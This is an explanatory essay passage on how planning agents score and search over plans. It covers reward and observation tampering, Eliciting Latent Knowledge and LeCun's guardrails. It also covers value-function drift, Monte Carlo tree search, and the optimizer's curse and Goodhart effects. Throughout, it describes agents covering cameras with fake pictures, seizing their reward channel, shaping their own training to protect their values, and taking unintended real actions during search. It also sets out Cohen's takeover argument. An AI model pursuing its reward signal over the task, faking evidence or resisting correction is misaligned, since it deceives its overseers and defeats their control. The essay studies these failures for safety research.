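State scoring rejects the photograph in the table because the state records that the bay is empty. But a learned model predicts the state as a list of numbers, and someone has to work out which of them represent "empty".

In a second grid from Everitt and colleagues, the agent sees only four tiles and can tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. If the evaluator counts the diamonds in view, the highest-scoring plan is to cover the lens with pictures and walk to the goal area. Their remedy, which Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012, is to score the agent's *belief state*, the internal summary from which the model predicts future observations. The lens starts clean and the agent can clean it again later, so keeping track of the real diamonds helps the model predict what a clean lens would show. An evaluator that takes the belief state as input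 can then count the real diamonds.

The remedy works only if observations sometimes reveal how the task is going. In the warehouse, someone would occasionally have to take down the photograph or count the boxes by hand. The remedy also depends on how the builder trained the model. MuZero trains its state to predict rewards, values and search results. If a photograph brings the same reward as real boxes throughout the recorded data, this training does not teach the state to distinguish them, and the state lacks the information the evaluator needs.

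Even when a state contains the right information, retraining the model can change how the state encodes it. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, one model represents 90% confidence in the first of two possibilities as (0.9, 0.1), and another represents the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). If the builder retrains the model but keeps the old evaluator, the agent may start to pursue the opposite of its previous goal.

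*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* defends Hibbard's idea and accepts that it requires an accurate model. It argues that an agent with an inaccurate model will fail in much simpler ways, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer. That is a fair answer for gross mistakes, but it doesn't help a builder whose model is accurate but whose evaluator misinterprets the model's state.

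Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu studied this problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report from the Alignment Research Center. In their main example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. A model predicts what the vault's camera will show after each sequence of actions, and a search picks a sequence whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some sequences end with the diamond stolen and the camera showing a fake image of it. The model may represent the theft internally even though the footage doesn't show it. The builder therefore trains a *reporter*, a network that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" from the model's internal state.

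Two different reporters can fit the training examples equally well. One translates what the model's state records, and the other predicts what a person watching the footage would answer. They disagree only when the footage fools people, including the people who label the examples, so more examples of the same kind can't settle which reporter the builder has trained. The 2021 report describes how each of a series of proposed training methods might still produce the wrong reporter.

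The same thing can happen to any evaluator that learns from human scores. Max H's sketch, for example, allows an evaluator trained on worlds that people have scored. If those people looked at camera images of the loading bay, the evaluator may have learned how full the bay looks, in which case it will give the photograph 20 points. It would then in effect be scoring observations, even though it takes a state as its input.

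### Would an advanced agent tamper with its reward?

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that learning from reward leads to tampering even if nobody programs the agent to value the signal. Suppose people send a large reward whenever the bay is full, and the agent has to work out what they like. It can suppose that reward comes from a full bay, or that reward is whatever number arrives on the channel. Every reward it has received fits both hypotheses, and no observation can refute the second. The agent therefore has a reason to find out what happens when the number arrives while the bay is empty. If the reward still comes, controlling the channel is a better plan than filling the bay.

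Cohen's essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* goes through the six assumptions behind this argument and mentions cases in which each might fail.

| Assumption | Where it might fail |
|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person | An agent that wins at chess without considering where reward comes from |
| It weighs the costs and benefits of learning rationally | An agent kept close to imitating people |
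| It has no strong built-in bias against the hypothesis that reward is the signal itself | An agent that has only ever seen chessboards |
| It can test the two hypotheses cheaply | An agent with a short horizon, for which a test uses up too much of its time |
| With a rich action set, it can probably do anything that theory does not rule out | An agent sealed in a room with its operator |
| It beats weaker opponents wherever winning is possible | An agent of merely human ability |

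The argument concerns agents able to take over the world, and Cohen does not extend it to human-level systems. In their popular account in The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter conclude that humanity would probably not survive the deployment of agents that meet the assumptions.

Critics of the first assumption reply that an agent trained with rewards need not try to obtain them, just as people don't generally try to maximise the brain's reward signals. Cohen answers with the example of an agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another, 50 times each. To do well, it has to work out in the first few rounds what produces reward and then do more of it, which amounts to pursuing reward deliberately. He also thinks the comparison with people fails because many human drives are innate rather than learned from reward.

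This dispute matters more for trained policies than for planners. In a planner with reward scoring, the joining code adds up predicted rewards and picks the largest total, so the planner's objective is clear. The remaining uncertainty is about what the world model predicts will happen to the reward if the agent interferes with the channel. The third and fourth assumptions in the table matter most here, and a builder has some control over both through the model's training and the length of the horizon.

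Cohen also rejects the remedies of Everitt and colleagues. He thinks tampering with the reward function is not a real problem for agents that plan with a model. If the builder writes the function into the planner and leaves it out of the world model, the model cannot predict that any action will change it. He takes tampering with the input more seriously, and expects an advanced agent to build helpers that feed it high-scoring observations. He thinks scoring belief states would prevent this only if people could write a perfect world model by hand.

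That last requirement seems too strong. Everitt and colleagues allow for a learned model, provided that its states track the task and the evaluator interprets them correctly. But they don't explain how a builder can ensure the correct interpretation, and the reporter problem suggests that labels based on sensor readings won't be enough. So the two sides disagree less than they seem to. State scoring removes the incentive to tamper if the evaluator interprets the model's states correctly, but nobody has a general method for ensuring that it does.

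### LeCun's fixed cost and guardrails

Yann LeCun has proposed a planner that uses no reward signals. His 2022 position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* splits the evaluator into two parts. An *intrinsic cost*, which neither training nor anyone outside can alter, measures the "discomfort" of a present or predicted state. A trainable *critic* estimates future intrinsic cost. In his 2024 Harvard lecture *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun added *guardrails*, unchangeable cost terms that apply to every state along a plan. The planner looks for the actions that minimise C(s_H) + Σ_t Σ_i G_i(s_t), where C is the task cost, G_i is the i-th guardrail, s_t is the predicted state at step t, and H is the final step.

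The lecture lists being controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning" as a requirement for advanced machine intelligence, a phrase now in the name of LeCun's company, AMI Labs. The case for the design is serious. A language model that answers token by token has no step that checks the outcome against a safety rule, so its makers have to hope that training has instilled good habits. In LeCun's design, the program calculates the cost of every action before the agent takes it. Operators can give the agent a new task by replacing C, without retraining the rest. The costs take states as input, so they reject the photograph if they evaluate the state correctly, and the agent can't raise its score by tampering because the number it would have to change can't be edited. The planner can also allow for uncertainty by scoring each plan on its worst predicted outcome. If it breaks a long plan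 into stages, as in the lecture's example of travelling from New York to Paris, guardrails apply at every level of detail.

The formula alone doesn't guarantee that every plan satisfies the guardrails. Suppose cutting a corner lowers the cart's task cost by 10 and raises a guardrail cost by 8. The sum falls by 2, so the cart cuts the corner. The strongest version of the proposal requires the builder to treat guardrails as limits that a plan can't break, however much it lowers the other costs.

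Although the cost function is "immutable", the perception module and world model that supply its input continue to learn, and retraining them can change what that input means. One of LeCun's arguments against language models also applies to planners. He writes that because each token may be wrong, the chance that a whole answer is right falls exponentially with its length. Errors in a world model can compound in the same way, with the same caveats, and a guardrail on the fiftieth predicted state can only evaluate that prediction, which may be wrong.

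### Can anyone write the intrinsic cost?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objects that the design omits its most important component. In *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, he finds only a few specific suggestions for the intrinsic cost in the 2022 paper, such as low cost for interacting with people or perceiving joy in them, and high cost for their pain. The paper also suggests hunger, pain and curiosity, which Byrnes thinks would work against human control.

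Because the paper gives no code, Byrnes constructs a version that LeCun might accept. People watch video from the robot and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on five questions: is the robot interacting with humans, are humans nearby feeling joy, is the robot in human company, is someone praising it, and is someone in pain? The builder trains a network to predict a weighted average of the ratings, then freezes it and makes it part of the intrinsic cost.

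A capable agent could do well on this measure by making films with odd textures that happen to produce extreme ratings. This is a form of input tampering, and LeCun could reply that his cost takes the state of the world as input, not video frames. That reply wouldn't work against Byrnes's other example, in which the agent straps people to beds and keeps them on morphine and heroin, and in their delirium they thank it again and again. Those people really are in company, free of pain and full of praise, so an evaluator that correctly interprets the true state would still give this outcome the highest score on those five questions. Scoring the state removes the incentive to fake the evidence, but it doesn't make the goal a good one, as Everitt and colleagues also say of their own designs.

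Byrnes guesses that some failure of the same general kind as the morphine plan is fairly likely, and he sees no strong reason to believe it won't happen. He doesn't think the architecture is hopeless, since people have something like an intrinsic cost and many of them are kind. But he objects that LeCun treats the hardest part as a detail to fill in later. The objection is more pressing because LeCun insists on a cost that nobody can modify, which would prevent the cost from drifting but also prevent anyone from fixing it if it were wrong.

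Builders can also use a language model to score a described state against instructions in ordinary English, an option that doesn't appear in Byrnes's extracts from the 2022 paper. This makes it much easier to write down a sensible goal, because nobody has to reduce "don't drug people" to five ratings. But the description may be incomplete, and the language model may score a very strange state differently than its builder would.

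### How a value function drifts from the reward

The trainable critic raises a separate problem because it is a value function that covers everything beyond the planning horizon. If the cart predicts ten seconds ahead during an eight-hour shift, the fixed intrinsic cost scores only those ten seconds and the critic estimates the rest. If the critic has learned the wrong thing, even a perfect intrinsic cost may have little influence on which plan the search chooses.

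In *My AGI Threat Model*, Byrnes argues that a learned value function can't just copy the reward it learns from, because the two have different inputs. The reward function takes whatever its programmers connected to it, such as a button or a camera image, while the value function takes the concepts in the agent's world model. The value function can therefore assign a value to something that hasn't happened yet, such as "surgery on my own reward circuit", and the reward function doesn't determine what that value should be.

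Ambiguous evidence is one source of drift. A penalty each time the operators catch the agent lying fits "lying is bad" and "getting caught is bad" equally well. The learning process can also credit the wrong cause. Byrnes cites a woman who felt butterflies in her stomach on a date and thought it was love, but later found that she was getting flu. If the cart's deliveries go well on days when a certain supervisor is present, the value function may come to favour keeping that supervisor in the bay.

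Other problems may not appear until the agent has been in use for years. As its world model improves, a concept that its goal depends on can split into several concepts or stop matching anything in the model. For example, an agent that aims to do what its operator wants may at first assume that a person's wishes are consistent. When it later learns that people have conflicting wishes that depend on circumstances, its goal no longer has a single clear meaning. An agent may also shape its own training to protect its current values, much as people leave their phones in another room to avoid temptation.

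These are possibilities, and Byrnes supports them mostly with evidence from human psychology. Ordinary training pulls the value function towards the rewards the agent receives, and Byrnes accepts that the two may converge in some cases, especially when the reward is simple, but he doubts that they do so reliably. The danger is greatest in situations the agent has not yet met, because no reward has corrected the value function's estimates there.

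Byrnes was no more hopeful by the end of 2025. *My AGI safety research*, his review of that year, describes two approaches that he thinks have severe, perhaps insoluble, problems. One is to give the agent desirable aims directly, but these may not survive as it learns new concepts. The other is to base the reward function on human social instincts. His main worry about this approach is that those instincts may produce decent behaviour only in an agent that thinks at human speed and lives among people who can keep it in check. For 2026 he planned either to make progress on a solution, including pseudocode for reward functions, or to work towards a proof that none exists.

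Byrnes writes about a future kind of agent that learns as the brain does, and he guesses that language models will level off before they reach that point. Many researchers disagree with that guess, but his argument about value functions doesn't depend on it, because it applies to any planner that keeps learning V from experience.

### What the builder chooses, and how mistakes show

Reward scoring takes the least work and is a sensible choice where no action can affect the source of the reward, as in a board game. If it is the wrong choice, reward rises while an independent measure of the task stays flat. For example, the cart's points double but customers receive no more boxes. An earlier warning sign is high-scoring branches in the search tree that alter the counter, its settings or the people who operate it. A builder can look for these in a simulation that includes a harmless way to edit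 the reward.

Observation scoring suits a sensor that the agent can neither reach nor deceive. It also helps if the agent needs that sensor for its own task. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent which shares its observations with the evaluator has some incentive to keep them informative. The cart steers by its own camera, so it loses nothing by covering the one above the bay. A disagreement between the sensor and other evidence, such as a weekly count by hand, is a sign of trouble. The builder should keep that other evidence out of the score, because otherwise the search could favor plans that falsify it too.

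For most agents that act in the open world, scoring states by the present goal is the best of the three options, but only if the evaluator responds to the state. The builder can test this by hanging a photograph in front of the camera while the agent watches. If the score stays at 20 when it should fall to zero, either the world model no longer represents the bay as empty or the evaluator is scoring appearances. The builder should also keep a set of recorded scenes and score them again after each update to the world model. If their scores change, the evaluator may be misinterpreting the new states. If both tests go well and people who visit the site are still unhappy with outcomes that score highly, the problem is the goal, and changing the input won't fix it.

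A value function needs its own test whichever score the builder chooses. The builder records the function's estimate at the point where the search stopped, lets the agent carry on, and compares the estimate with the score the agent then earns. If the estimates are consistently too high after one kind of action, the search will favour that action more than it should. This comparison covers only the plans that the agent carried out, so the builder also has to test some of the rejected branches, using a simulation for any that would be dangerous.

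## Running the search, with one decision worked through

A world model and an evaluator can rate any single plan, but there are usually far too many plans to rate them all. MuZero adds only 800 predicted states to its tree for each move in a board game, and 50 in an Atari game. The search algorithm determines which states are added, so two agents with the same world model and evaluator can behave differently if they use different search algorithms or if one searches for longer.

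### One decision, step by step

MuZero uses a form of Monte Carlo tree search that *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* describes in full. For each action at each state in the tree, the program stores three main numbers: a *prior* P, the probability the proposer gives the action; a visit count N, the number of times the search has tried it; and a value Q, the average result of those tries. The search runs in rounds called *simulations*. Each one follows a path down the tree and adds a new state at the end.

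To *select* the path, the program starts at the present state and takes the action with the highest score on this formula:

Q + c × P × √ΣN / (1 + N)

Here ΣN is the total number of visits to all actions at that state. The first term favours actions that have done well so far. The second is a bonus that is larger for actions with a high prior and shrinks each time the search tries the action. Without this bonus, the search could settle on the first action that did fairly well. MuZero rescales values to between 0 and 1 so that they are comparable in size to the bonus in any game. The program applies the same rule at the next state, and so on until it reaches an action that no simulation has tried.

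The multiplier c is 1.25 + log((ΣN + 19,653)/19,652). The logarithm adds only 0.001 after 15 visits and 0.04 after 800, so c is close to 1.25 in searches of this size.

Suppose the warehouse cart stops at a junction and runs this search. It can take the main aisle, take the side aisle or wait, and each action's value is the estimated chance that the cart will deliver on time if it takes that action. After 15 visits, √ΣN is 3.87 and the scores are as follows.

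| Action | Prior | Visits | Value | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: main aisle | 0.6 | 10 | 0.50 | 1.25 × 0.6 × 3.87 / 11 = 0.26 | 0.76 |
| B: side aisle | 0.3 | 4 | 0.55 | 1.25 × 0.3 × 3.87 / 5 = 0.29 | 0.84 |
| C: wait | 0.1 | 1 | 0.40 | 1.25 × 0.1 × 3.87 / 2 = 0.24 | 0.64 |

The simulation takes B, even though the proposer gives A twice the probability, because ten visits have reduced A's bonus. After B, it keeps applying the same rule until it reaches an untried action, such as a left turn at the end of the side aisle. The program then *expands* the tree by using the world model to predict the state after the left turn and adding that state as a new branch. Next it *evaluates* the new state. The value function gives 0.9, and the proposer supplies priors for the actions available there. Each simulation calls the world model at most once, so the computation a search needs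 grows in proportion to the number of simulations.

The program then *backs up* the result to every action on the path. The result for the first action is r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿv, where r is the predicted reward at each of the n steps, v is the value of the new state, and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. MuZero sets γ to 1 in board games and 0.997 in Atari. If the cart earns nothing along the way and γ is 1, the result is 0.9. B's value rises to (4 × 0.55 + 0.9) / 5 = 0.62, and its visit count rises to five.

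In the next simulation B scores 0.87 and A scores 0.77, so the search chooses B again. If every further simulation through B returned 0.62, the search would choose B four more times before B's bonus shrank enough for A to score higher.

When the budget runs out, the agent *acts*. MuZero picks its real action with probability proportional to the visit counts, not the values. If the cart's search stopped after the sixteenth visit, it would take the main aisle with probability 10/16 and the side aisle with probability 5/16, although the side aisle has the higher value. Late in its Atari training, MuZero first raised the counts to the fourth power, which would give the main aisle 94%. Counts are a sensible basis for the choice because an action collects many visits only by scoring well repeatedly, while a high value may rest on one or two lucky estimates. But using them means that the budget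 can change the agent's choice. With a few dozen more simulations, the side aisle might well have received more visits than the main one, even with the same world model, evaluator and proposer.

The cart *replans* after one action, though MuZero doesn't always replan at every step. In its Atari tests, it searched on every fourth frame and repeated the chosen action in between.

The proposer never removes an action from the search, but giving an action a very low prior has nearly the same effect. Untried actions start with a value of zero. If one has a prior of 0.001, its bonus is still only 0.04 after 800 simulations, so the search won't try it while any alternative has a value of 0.5. MuZero checks legality only at the root of the tree. Deeper down, it relies on the proposer having learned not to suggest moves that never occur in its training games, and it can continue a branch past the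 end of the game. If a builder forbids an action only at the root, the search can still consider that action deeper in the tree.

### Sampling whole plans

A robot arm's action is a set of continuous quantities, such as how far to move the gripper in each direction, so there is no short list of actions to branch on. *V-JEPA 2* and the RoboJEPA models of Zholus and colleagues instead use the *cross-entropy method*, which works on entire action sequences. As *LeWorldModel* (2026) describes it, the program draws 300 sequences at random from a bell curve, and the world model predicts where each one leads. The program keeps the 30 with the lowest cost, fits a new bell curve to them, and draws again. After 30 rounds and 9,000 sequences, it returns the mean of the final bell curve.

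That mean may be a plan the world model has never evaluated. If half of the best sequences pass a pillar on the left and half on the right, their average runs into the pillar. Further rounds tend to concentrate the samples on one side, but a cautious builder would still run the final plan through the model before the robot moves.

*Manufacturing Differential Sparsity* (2026) reports that roboticists often prefer sampling to adjusting a plan by following gradients, because sampling performs better in navigation and in tasks where the robot pushes or grips things. Its main weakness is that it gets harder to apply as the number of quantities to choose grows. If half of the actions at each step are acceptable, a random ten-step sequence has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being acceptable throughout, and 300 random samples include such a sequence about 25% of the time. At 20 steps, that falls to 0.03%.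 The cross-entropy method copes better than plain random sampling because it uses partly good sequences to guide the next round.

Current systems vary this procedure. *PointWorld* (2026) uses a related method called MPPI, which weights the samples by how well they score. It draws 256 sequences in each of 20 rounds and predicts 30 steps ahead, usually in a few seconds. In the published experiments, the robot then carried out its plan without replanning, so new observations could not correct a wrong prediction along the way. *WA-JEPA* (2026) uses the world model's predictions to refine a single proposal instead of comparing many candidates.

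### Searching over a language model's suggestions

For a language agent, an action can be almost any piece of text, so a language model proposes a few candidates at each state. In most of the systems that *TreeFlex* (2026) reviews, the model also scores the partial solutions, and a fixed procedure chooses which to extend. Language Agent Tree Search uses Monte Carlo tree search for this. A 2025 web agent by Koh and colleagues uses best-first search, which always extends the most promising page found so far. SWE-Search (2025) repairs software by running Monte Carlo tree search over versions of the code.

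TreeFlex trains the language model to run its own search, treating each complete search as one training example. This moves the choice of branch out of the joining code and into the model's weights. A builder can read and work through a selection rule like MuZero's by hand, as above, but nobody can do that with a rule spread over billions of weights.

In *Learning to Search from Demonstration Sequences*, Mittal, Kang and Lee (2025) keep best-first search as an explicit algorithm but train the world model, the value function and the choice of branch together. They argue that joint training teaches the search to avoid states where the model is inaccurate. But because the parts are fitted to each other, testing any one of them alone is probably less informative about the agent than if they had been built separately.

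They also prove that if the shape of the tree is fixed, the search's values change continuously as the parts' parameters change. If the shape can vary, there is no such guarantee, because a tiny change may send the search down a different branch. In the cart's tree, lowering B's value from 0.55 to 0.46 would have sent the simulation through A. Their search also backs up the best result found below an action instead of the average, and with that rule B's value would have jumped to at least 0.9 after a single good estimate. A small retraining of one part is therefore a reason to test the whole planner again.

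### Imagining a step or carrying it out

MuZero simulates every step of its search with its learned model and acts only after the search ends. Many web agents have no world model that predicts websites well enough to plan with, so they explore by clicking on the real site. This shows them the true next page, but they have to return to the earlier page before they can try another branch.

The agent by Koh and colleagues returns to an earlier page by resetting the website and replaying its actions, which is possible on a test site but not on someone else's online shop. *WebOperator* (2025) describes a more careful method. Actions that affect only temporary state can usually be undone, but others can't, so the agent rebuilds the earlier page in a second browser tab. It compares each page along the way with a stored snapshot and switches to the new tab only if they all match. This keeps the agent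 from losing its place but does less to protect the outside world, because both tabs are connected to the same website. If the path included placing an order, a full replay would place it again.

*Clearing the Fog* (2026) covers two other ways to return. On a shopping site, the agent clicks "Back", so the browser and the agent's record of its position move together. In a database task, the program only moves a pointer in its own record. That is enough if the abandoned branch only read from the database, but if the branch deleted a row, moving the pointer won't restore the row. SWE-Search saves each state of the code in a tree of versions, so it can restore the earlier files. Running steps in a copy like this gives the agent true observations and lets it undo its changes, so it is probably the best choice wherever a copy is possible. The agent can't work in a copy when it has to move money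 out of a real bank account or email a colleague, and it may not be able to undo those actions.

Max H's pseudocode executes the actions on all its branches as it searches, and has no way to undo them. Suppose the task is to make sure that someone from the office attends a meeting in Paris tomorrow. On one branch the agent buys a train ticket, on another it books a flight, and on a third it asks a colleague to go instead. By the time one branch reaches the target score and the search stops, the agent has bought the ticket, booked the flight and asked the colleague, who has cancelled her weekend plans, even though no branch included all three actions.

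Actions taken in one branch can also make predictions in another wrong. If the account holds £200 and each ticket costs £150, the prediction that there is enough money can be correct in both branches until a ticket is bought in one of them. The number of such side effects grows quickly. With three actions on each shortlist, a search four steps deep executes up to 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 actions to find a four-action plan.

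Max H points out that a perfect world model would make execution during the search unnecessary, so a better world model reduces the harm done by exploring. But it also lets the agent complete a long plan before doing anything a person could notice, unless someone examines the tree. It is sensible for most builders to let the search execute steps that only read information, and to only simulate steps that pay, send or delete until the search is over. Someone still has to sort the actions correctly, because opening a link in an email can look like reading but may confirm a purchase.

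### How much ability search adds

AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program of 2017, played far better with search than without it. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, compared the full program with its neural network alone, which played the move it rated most probable. On the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games, the network alone reached 3,055, slightly below the early version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion (3,144). With five seconds of search per move, the same network reached 5,185, far above the version that beat Lee Sedol (3,739). A tester who examined only the network would have badly underestimated the program.

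However, the network had learned from search, which chose the moves in each of 29 million training games while the network learned to predict its choices. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jessica Hamrick and colleagues at DeepMind measured how much search contributes at each stage by training variants of MuZero on eight tasks. The tasks were three Pac-Man-like or adventure video games, three simulated control problems, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and Go on a small board. They scored performance on a scale from 0% for an untrained network to 100% for full MuZero.

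| Where the agent uses tree search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (the model looks one step ahead in training) | 46.7% |
| Only to compute what the network should learn | 68.5% |
| Only to choose actions during training | 66.7% |
| For both of these, but not when tested | 90.3% |
| Throughout, including when tested | 100% |

Search helped mostly during training, and the network kept that benefit when the search was removed. Only small-board Go and Acrobot, a task of swinging up a jointed pendulum, gained strongly from search at test time. This weakens the case for making a trained planner safe by switching off its search, since the typical agent here would keep about nine-tenths of its ability.

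More search at test time did not reliably improve the agents either. When Hamrick and colleagues raised the number of simulations to 625, the median score fell 4.7 percentage points below the baseline, possibly because errors in the model built up. Replacing the learned model with the true simulator gave a median gain of only about two points. In Go, by contrast, MuZero's play kept improving in the original experiments with up to ten seconds of search per move, about a hundred times longer than the searches it had trained with. In Atari, the benefit levelled off at around 100 simulations.

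Search can improve training, and more training can also reduce the search needed at test time. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured this tradeoff in Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. He trained about 200 AlphaZero-style agents on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, then varied the search of agents trained on the largest board from one node to 512. Using ten times as much computing power in training made up for using about 15 times less at test time, down to a search of a single node. Jones had expected the same improvement to take much less computing power at test time than in training. His explanation is that a search has to solve only the current position, while training has to improve play across all positions.

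If the rate Jones found held elsewhere, a cap that cut an agent's search from 512 nodes to 34 would lose its effect once somebody trained the network with ten times the computing power. Anyone who obtains a trained network can also make it play better without further training by giving it a longer search. The exact rate is unlikely to carry over to an agent that plans in the open world, because Hex has very simple rules and the world model in these experiments was perfect.

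Chess offers a way to test how far training can go without search. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, took positions from 10 million human games and had the chess engine Stockfish, which does search, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move. They trained a network with 270 million parameters on the resulting 15.3 billion estimates. The network plays the move with the highest predicted chance of winning and doesn't look ahead. Its fast-chess rating on the website Lichess was 2,895 against people, which is grandmaster level, but only 2,299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for the gap, including that programs exploit the network's occasional tactical mistakes more than people do.

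They also ran a tournament that included two established programs with and without search. The tournament ratings are on a separate scale from the ratings against people.

| Program | Network that proposes moves, alone | Network that values positions, alone | Both, with 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

Search added at least 440 points to the better of the two networks in each program. The new network scored 2,299 in this tournament, about 170 points below AlphaZero with search, and solved almost as many chess puzzles (95.4% against 95.6%). Ruoss and colleagues warn against reading too much into comparisons between engines with different training and inputs, but comparisons within each row of the table are fairer.

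Their network had some help from search. In completely won positions, it rated many moves at nearly 100% and drifted between different ways of winning, sometimes until the game was drawn. When its top five moves all scored above 99% and Stockfish agreed, Stockfish chose the move instead. The network judged positions well but had trouble sticking to a plan, which search helps with. Even so, an agent without a search routine can have much of the ability of one that searches, if a searching program supplied its training data.

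Whether search helps depends on how well it fits the rest of the system. Hamrick and colleagues replaced MuZero's tree search with breadth-first search, which examines every action at one level before going deeper. Performance collapsed, even with the true simulator in place of the learned model. In Sokoban, evaluating all five possible moves and taking the one with the highest value worked much worse than following the proposer without search. Their explanation is that the value function had rarely been trained on the results of moves to which the proposer gives low probability, and it rated some of them far too highly.

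*The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It proves that random search over long horizons can fail with high probability even if the model and the value function are perfect. It also reports that adding planning to MR.Q, an agent that normally acts without it, made it perform worse. TD-MPC2 benefits from planning even though its world model is less accurate than MR.Q's.

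A better search can also make a system more capable without changing the model. *Sampling-based Kinodynamic Planning with World Models* (2026) took a frozen, off-the-shelf world model and replaced the cross-entropy method and MPPI with planners from classical robotics, which grow a tree of reachable states. On a real robot, the new planners solved 29 of 30 problems, compared with 23 for the older methods. The gap was widest when the robot had to make a detour before pushing an object, where the new planners solved 9 of 10 problems and the older methods solved 5. In simulation, the new planners matched or beat the older methods with about a tenth as many predictions, and planned up to 13.8 times faster. Testing the world model alone could not have revealed this difference, because both sets of planners used the same model.

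## How search selects for errors in the model and the score

A planner that picks the plan with the highest score tends to pick one whose score is too high, even if the evaluator is right on average. The top plan usually ranks first partly because it is good and partly because the evaluator overrated it. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name. In the paper's simplest example, three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so it overstates the chosen option's value by 0.85 on average.

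The error can come from the world model as easily as from the evaluator. If the cart's model wrongly predicts that an aisle is clear, a plan that uses the aisle gets a high score, and the search may choose it for that reason. This is called *model exploitation*, and it can happen even if the program has no intention to cheat.

### A hundred plans

Suppose the cart compares 100 plans. The plans' true values and the errors in their scores are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each score is the sum of the two, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.51, so the winning score averages 2.51 × 1.41 = 3.5. True values and errors vary equally, so on average half of any score is true value, and the winner is worth about 1.8. A perfect evaluator would have found a plan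 worth about 2.5.

| Plans compared | Winner's score | Winner's true value | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

More search still helps here, because the winner's true value keeps rising. But its score rises twice as fast, which is a problem for any agent that compares the score with a fixed threshold. For example, the agent in Max H's sketch stops searching when a state scores above ten million, and a builder might let the cart take a risky route only if the predicted gain is large enough. As the search grows, the agent becomes more likely to meet such a threshold by mistake.

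The overstatement also shrinks as the plans' true values lie further apart, a finding that Smith and Winkler kept in their 2007 correction to their original figures. If one plan is far better than the rest, the search picks it despite the errors.

Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction, which moves each score towards the value expected before the estimate. In the example, it multiplies each score by σ_V² / (σ_V² + σ_X²), where σ_V is the standard deviation of the true values and σ_X that of the errors. With 100 equally noisy scores, this halves every score but keeps the ranking, so the agent makes the same choice with a more realistic forecast. The ranking can change when some scores are noisier than others. A familiar plan that scores 3 with σ_X = 1 is worth 1.5 after the correction, while a strange plan that scores 4 with σ_X = 2 is worth only 0.8. But the builder has to know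 how large the errors are for each kind of plan. If the builder underestimates them for some unusual kind, a wide search will tend to find plans of that kind.

### When errors have heavy tails

Normally distributed errors are rarely extreme. In a *heavy-tailed* distribution, the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows, so enormous values occasionally occur. Suppose the true values are as before, but the chance that an error exceeds x is 1/x² for every x above 1. The largest of 100 such errors is typically about 12, and the largest of 10,000 is about 120, while the best true value among the plans rises only from 2.5 to 3.9. The error therefore almost always determines which plan is chosen. A plan picked at random is worth 0 on average, and searching 10,000 plans instead of 100 reduces the average true value of the chosen plan from about 0.3 to 0.03.

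Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved the general result. They write the score as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is an independent error, and study the average of V among options that score at least t. If X is heavy-tailed (in a slightly stronger sense than the standard one) and V has sufficiently lighter tails, this average falls back to the ordinary average of V as t grows, so very strong selection is no better than none. If the tail of X falls faster than any exponential and V has no upper limit, the average grows without limit as t grows.

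They mainly study the training of language models, where developers usually penalise a model for departing from its original behaviour. That penalty doesn't rule out failure when errors are heavy-tailed. A model can behave as it did before nearly all the time and very occasionally give an answer that the evaluator overrates enormously. Its average score can then be arbitrarily high while the penalty stays close to zero and the true value hardly changes.

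Kwa and colleagues also examined scores from two real evaluators of language-model text, and the distributions looked light-tailed apart from one ambiguous result on random text. This is mildly reassuring, but they note that light-tailed scores only suggest light-tailed errors, and that the independence their selection results assume probably fails in practice. A planner's world model can also produce extreme errors. If errors multiply from one predicted step to the next, their product tends towards a heavy-tailed distribution. Capping the score stops one huge error from dominating, but bad plans may still reach the cap along with good ones.

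### When more search corrects errors

In the calculations so far, the search considers more plans and scores each one once. A search can also use its budget to examine the same plans more closely, which has the opposite effect. Suppose the cart scores each of the 100 plans 16 times, with independent errors, and averages the scores. The standard deviation of the error falls to 0.25. The winner now scores 2.6 and is worth 2.4, close to the best possible 2.5.

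Monte Carlo tree search does something similar. An overrated action attracts more visits, and if the later estimates are more accurate, they pull its average down. In a game, a deeper search also reaches positions where the result is obvious or the game is over. But the extra estimates help only if they contain new information. If the value function makes the same mistake about every state in a branch, averaging its estimates preserves the mistake.

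Searching deeper doesn't guarantee better decisions either. Around 1980 the computer scientist Dana Nau showed that in certain artificial games, a program with an imperfect evaluator chooses worse moves when it looks further ahead. At each level of the tree, the search takes the highest or lowest of several noisy estimates, which can add error faster than the extra depth removes it. Chess programs don't usually have this problem, probably because neighbouring positions in chess tend to have similar values, whereas in Nau's games their values are largely unrelated.

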